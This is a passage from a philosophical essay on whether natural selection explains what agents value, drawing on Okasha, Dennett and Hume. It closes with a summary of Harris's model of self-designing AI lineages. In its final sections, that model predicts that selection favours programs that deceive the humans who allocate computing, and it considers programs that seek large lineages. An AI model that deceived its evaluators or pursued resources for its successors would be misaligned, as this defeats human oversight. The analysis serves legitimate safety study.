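A utility function for reproduction would also have to specify what is reproducing. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha examines when we can treat organisms, genes or groups as agents. According to Robert Wilson's review of the book, Okasha's main condition is unity of purpose, meaning that an agent's traits must have evolved because they contributed to one overall goal, usually the organism's fitness. A cactus can meet this condition, so a biologist can treat its spines as a strategy against herbivores even though the cactus has no mind.

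Genes within one organism can undermine this unity. In many plants, the genes in mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, pass to the next generation through seeds but not pollen. Some of these genes stop the plant from making pollen. For example, a plant might normally bear 100 seeds and father another 100 through its pollen. If it made no pollen, it could use the saved resources to make 20 extra seeds.

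| | Seeds borne | Seeds fathered | Copies of a mitochondrial gene | Expected copies of a nuclear gene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant with pollen | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Plant without pollen | 120 | 0 | 120 | 60 |

A gene in the cell's nucleus has a one in two chance of entering each seed that the plant bears or fathers, so male sterility reduces its copies by 40 per cent while increasing the mitochondrial gene's copies by 20 per cent. Okasha says we can regard male sterility as a goal of the mitochondrial genes but not of the plant.

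Such conflicts are the exception. When cells divide fairly to make eggs and sperm, every nuclear gene has the same chance of being included, so a gene can usually spread only by helping the whole organism reproduce. Okasha compares this to a veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules without knowing who will benefit. Groups rarely have an equally effective safeguard. In some stingless bees, far more larvae develop into queens than the colony can use. Okasha therefore accepts groups as agents only when they are integrated enough to resemble a single organism.

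Wilson doubts that the condition settles where agency lies. In red fire ants, workers that have one version of a gene kill queens that lack it, probably recognising them by smell. This looks like a gene eliminating its rival, but Wilson asks why we can't simply describe what the workers do. He also points out that humans are agents despite a good deal of internal conflict, so unity of purpose must come in degrees. If he is right, the causal claim is unaffected, since the same births and deaths explain the behaviour either way. The content claim has a larger problem, because the plant's genes have different "interests" and the history of selection doesn't determine which of them a utility function for the plant should include.

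### When fitness corresponds to utility

Selection does not always maximise fitness, even at a single level. One copy of the sickle-cell gene gives some protection against malaria, but two copies cause a serious disease. If fitness were 0.9 with no copies, 1 with one copy and 0.2 with two, selection would hold the gene at a frequency of one in nine. Only about 20 per cent of people would then be born with one copy, the fittest combination, because on average half the children of two parents with one copy each inherit either two copies or none. Selection can also fail to maximise fitness when the fitness of a trait depends on how common it is. Okasha concludes that only evidence about particular traits, and no general theorem, can justify treating organisms as well adapted.

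Okasha also examines six areas in which well-adapted behaviour may differ from rational choice: cooperation, fairness, trust, circular preferences, risk, and choices between present and future. Circular preferences raise the most basic problem, because if an animal prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, its choices don't maximise any utility function, including one based on offspring. Risk matters because the best policy for a lineage can lower some members' own expected number of offspring, as with the plants in wet and dry years. Okasha replies to all six arguments, often by redescribing the options, but he treats the idea that an animal is a rational agent as a rule of thumb that can fail.

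Fitness and utility correspond most closely when the environment is stable, individuals face separate risks, fitness does not depend on how common a trait is, and an organism's genes benefit from the same outcomes. Even then, the correspondence concerns behaviour in familiar conditions. A biologist may infer from such behaviour that an animal maximises offspring, while the animal's own motives are hunger, fear and affection. Human motives can extend well beyond self-interest. Sterelny's *From fitness to utility* describes Herbert Gintis's proposal to keep the economist's utility-maximising agent but drop the assumption that it is selfish, since genes and culture have shaped human psychology together.

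### Purposes without a designer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett makes the best case for letting natural selection end the regress of utilities. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) argues that a shopping list in the head, like one on paper, gets its meaning from its place in a larger scheme of purposes, which comes from natural selection. He thus rejects the common view that a written list has meaning only because the shopper's thoughts do, and that those thoughts have meaning by themselves.

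He illustrates this with someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and plans to hibernate in a capsule until then. To keep the capsule safe for four hundred years, the sleeper builds a robot that can find energy, avoid dangers and deal with other robots. The robot will have to form plans that nobody foresaw. Most people would say that its purposes still derive from those of its builder. But our genes depend on us in much the same way, so if the robot's purposes are derived, ours are too. Selection has no mind and foresees nothing, so on this account purposes can be real without coming from an earlier mind.

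Dennett argues that the purposes of natural selection are as real as ours and only harder to see, because of their scale and slowness. In a reply to critics, he says that explaining a trait by selection is the same kind of explanation as explaining an action by a person's reasons. If we take this literally, our purposes trace back to "Mother Nature", which has purposes of its own, and we can ask where those came from. Okasha thinks it is much harder to justify treating selection as an agent than treating organisms as agents.

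*Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2021), by a philosopher who shares Dennett's naturalism, traces their disagreement to Dennett's view that we find design in nature only by interpreting it as if it had intentions, which leaves some freedom in how we read its purposes. If nature's purposes depend on an interpreter, they can't be the source of all purposes, because the interpreter must already have some. The causal claim needs only a more modest reading, which avoids this difficulty. Talk of Mother Nature's purposes can be short for facts about which ancestors reproduced and why, and these facts would have produced thirst and affection even if nobody had ever interpreted them.

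### From what is to what ought to be

David Hume observed in 1740 that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. The history of selection describes only what happened. *Adaptation executors* calls evolution a "historical-statistical macrofact about which ancestors did in fact reproduce". Deriving a reason to reproduce from that history requires a further premise, for example that everyone ought to do what helped their ancestors to reproduce. That premise is itself a claim about what ought to be, and an unattractive one, because some ancestors left more children by deceiving or attacking others.

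Agents that understand where their aims came from can also reject them. Imagine that Dennett's robot discovers after two centuries why it exists. It likes studying the stars, and carrying the sleeper's capsule slows it down, so it can still ask why it should go on carrying it. People who accept Darwin's explanation of their origins and choose not to have children are in a similar position, because the explanation doesn't change what they want.

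A defender of selection can answer that people who reject one evolved aim do so because of other motives that selection helped shape. A nun who gives up having children acts from devotion, and a scientist who does so may act from curiosity. Selection probably shaped the capacity for both. This is a good defence of the claim that selection shaped people's values, although upbringing and culture also help explain them. It does not show that people value reproduction itself, since people who let one evolved value override another are not acting on a hidden wish to reproduce.

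Another answer is that reasons come from what agents want. A thirsty person has a reason to drink because she is thirsty, and she doesn't first have to justify her thirst. If this view is correct, a base-level utility needs only a cause, which selection can provide. But people who do not want children then lack this kind of reason to have them. Selection ends the regress by supplying wants, without giving reproduction special authority over the other things people want.

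A third answer is that later generations may want children more, because people who don't want them leave few descendants. If 10 per cent of a population had twice as many children as everyone else, and children always took after their parents, that group would make up 78 per cent of the population after five generations. Real children resemble their parents much less reliably, but contraception could well favour a direct desire for children where a desire for sex used to be enough. The content claim may therefore become truer. The normative claim would follow only if whatever survives is right, which Pyinya had to assume in order to label surviving histories.

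### Agents that design their successors

Biological parents cannot choose most of what their children inherit, but an AI system that designs its own successor could change almost everything at once. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) asks how selection would affect lineages of such systems.

Without mutation, mean fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean, a result due to the geneticist Ronald Fisher. If half of a population has fitness 1 and half has fitness 3, the mean is 2 and the variance is 1, so the next generation's mean is 2.5. Mutation can reverse this gain. In Harris's model with two traits, mutations as wide as a fitness peak reduce the population's growth factor to 38 per cent of what the peak alone would allow. A peak of height 2 that is this narrow therefore multiplies the population by 0.76 each generation.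 A peak of height 1.5 that is ten times as wide as the mutations multiplies it by 1.36, so the population on the lower peak outgrows the one on the higher peak.

To model self-designing AIs, Harris replaces mutation with a tree of programs. Each program $m$ proposes successor $n$ with probability $Q_{nm}$, and no lineage returns to an earlier program. The fitness $f_n$ is the amount of computing that people give to program $n$'s descendants. People control $f$ but not $Q$, since a program's proposals depend on how it works.

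Fitness need not rise in this model. In the simplest tree, each program has only one possible successor, and fitness could halve with each generation, approaching zero. Each program makes up its whole generation, so there is no alternative to select. Designing a worse successor could also be a necessary step towards a better one later.

What matters in the long run is the success of a program's descendants. Start with one unit of program $n$ and let $Z_n(s)$ be the total amount of its descendants after $s$ generations. The lineage exponent is

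$$g_n=\lim_{s\to\infty}Z_n(s)^{1/s},$$

when this limit exists. It equals the geometric mean, over generations, of the average fitness within each generation. For example, program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1 and descendants with a fitness of 2.

| Generations | Descendants of A | Descendants of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
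| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 512 |
| Lineage exponent | 1 | 2 |

B's lineage takes over even though B received less computing than A. A program's exponent is at least as high as that of any of its descendants, because their descendants are also its descendants.

Harris then finds a condition under which fitness reaches its maximum. Every program must have at least a fixed probability $\eta$ of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only locked copies. If reachable fitness also has an upper limit $f^*$, nearly the whole population eventually has a fitness close to $f^*$.

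The proof compares growth rates. Suppose $f^*$ is 10 and $\eta$ is 0.2. Locked programs with fitness above 9 multiply by more than 9 in every generation, while programs with fitness of 9 or less multiply by at most 9. Unlocked programs with fitness above 9 multiply by at most 10, but a fifth of their offspring join the locked programs with fitness above 9, so the number outside that group multiplies by at most 8. The locked programs with fitness above 9 therefore take over, and the same argument works for any threshold closer to 10.

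The condition is demanding, and it has the odd consequence that the share of locked programs approaches 100 per cent, so almost all programs in a population of self-designing AIs eventually stop redesigning themselves. A weaker condition, under which each program produces a successor as fit as itself with probability at least $\eta$, guarantees only that the long-run geometric mean is at least $\eta f^*$. Average fitness can then keep rising and falling. If fitness has no upper limit, large numbers of useless programs can reappear even with locking.

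### Human utility and deception

High fitness means that people have given a program's descendants a lot of computing, but the program may not be good for people. Harris writes $\mu(f)$ for the average human utility of programs with fitness $f$. If $\mu$ is continuous, and therefore bounded on the range from 0 to $f^*$, then under locking and bounded fitness the expected utility converges to $\mu(f^*)$. This is reassuring only if the fittest programs are also useful. If people benefited most from programs with fitness 5 and the highest reachable fitness were 8, the population's fitness would still end near 8.

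Catastrophes can make expected utility misleading. If a program of zero fitness could cause an unlimited loss, expected utility might fall without limit even as such programs became extremely rare.

Harris's model of deception divides fitness into $f=f_C+f_D$, where $f_C$ comes from real capability and $f_D$ from deceiving the people who decide which programs may reproduce. If capability can contribute up to 6 and deception up to 4, total fitness reaches its maximum of 10 only when both contribute fully. Under the locking condition, the population therefore evolves towards maximum capability and maximum deception.

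The result depends on Harris's assumption that programs can improve in capability and deception independently. If each unit of deception reduced capability by two units, the fittest program would have a capability of 6 and no deception. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgment. Programs might still exploit flaws in the tests, but selection would no longer specifically favour deceiving human evaluators. He presents these conclusions as provisional because his programs do not communicate, form coalitions or respond to what people do.

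### What selection still explains

When one program designs another, the designer's goals partly explain the successor's utility. This brings back the regress of teachers, because each generation teaches the next. In Harris's model the regress leads back to people, who control the computing, and natural selection helps to explain what people want. The causal claim therefore still holds, but indirectly. Selection among programs still explains which lineages become common, but it explains less about why a particular program values what it does.

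The claim that evolved agents value reproduction may fit programs that design their own successors better than it fits animals. An animal's wishes for its descendants have almost no effect on the genes they inherit, but a program can act on its wishes when it designs a successor. Selection could then favour programs that explicitly want large lineages. This goes beyond Harris's model, in which Harris treats a program's proposals as mechanical and deliberately attributes no intentions to it.

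Programs with other goals might behave in the same way. A program that wanted to prove as many theorems as possible would also design successors that were good at obtaining computing, since they would need it for their proofs. Its lineage might grow as fast as that of a program that wanted only descendants, in which case selection would not distinguish them. The two programs would behave differently if people offered extra computing to lineages that gave up mathematics. The program that wanted descendants would accept, while a program that cared only about theorems would refuse. Its lineage would shrink as a result, but that would give it a reason to accept only if it valued a large lineage for its own sake.
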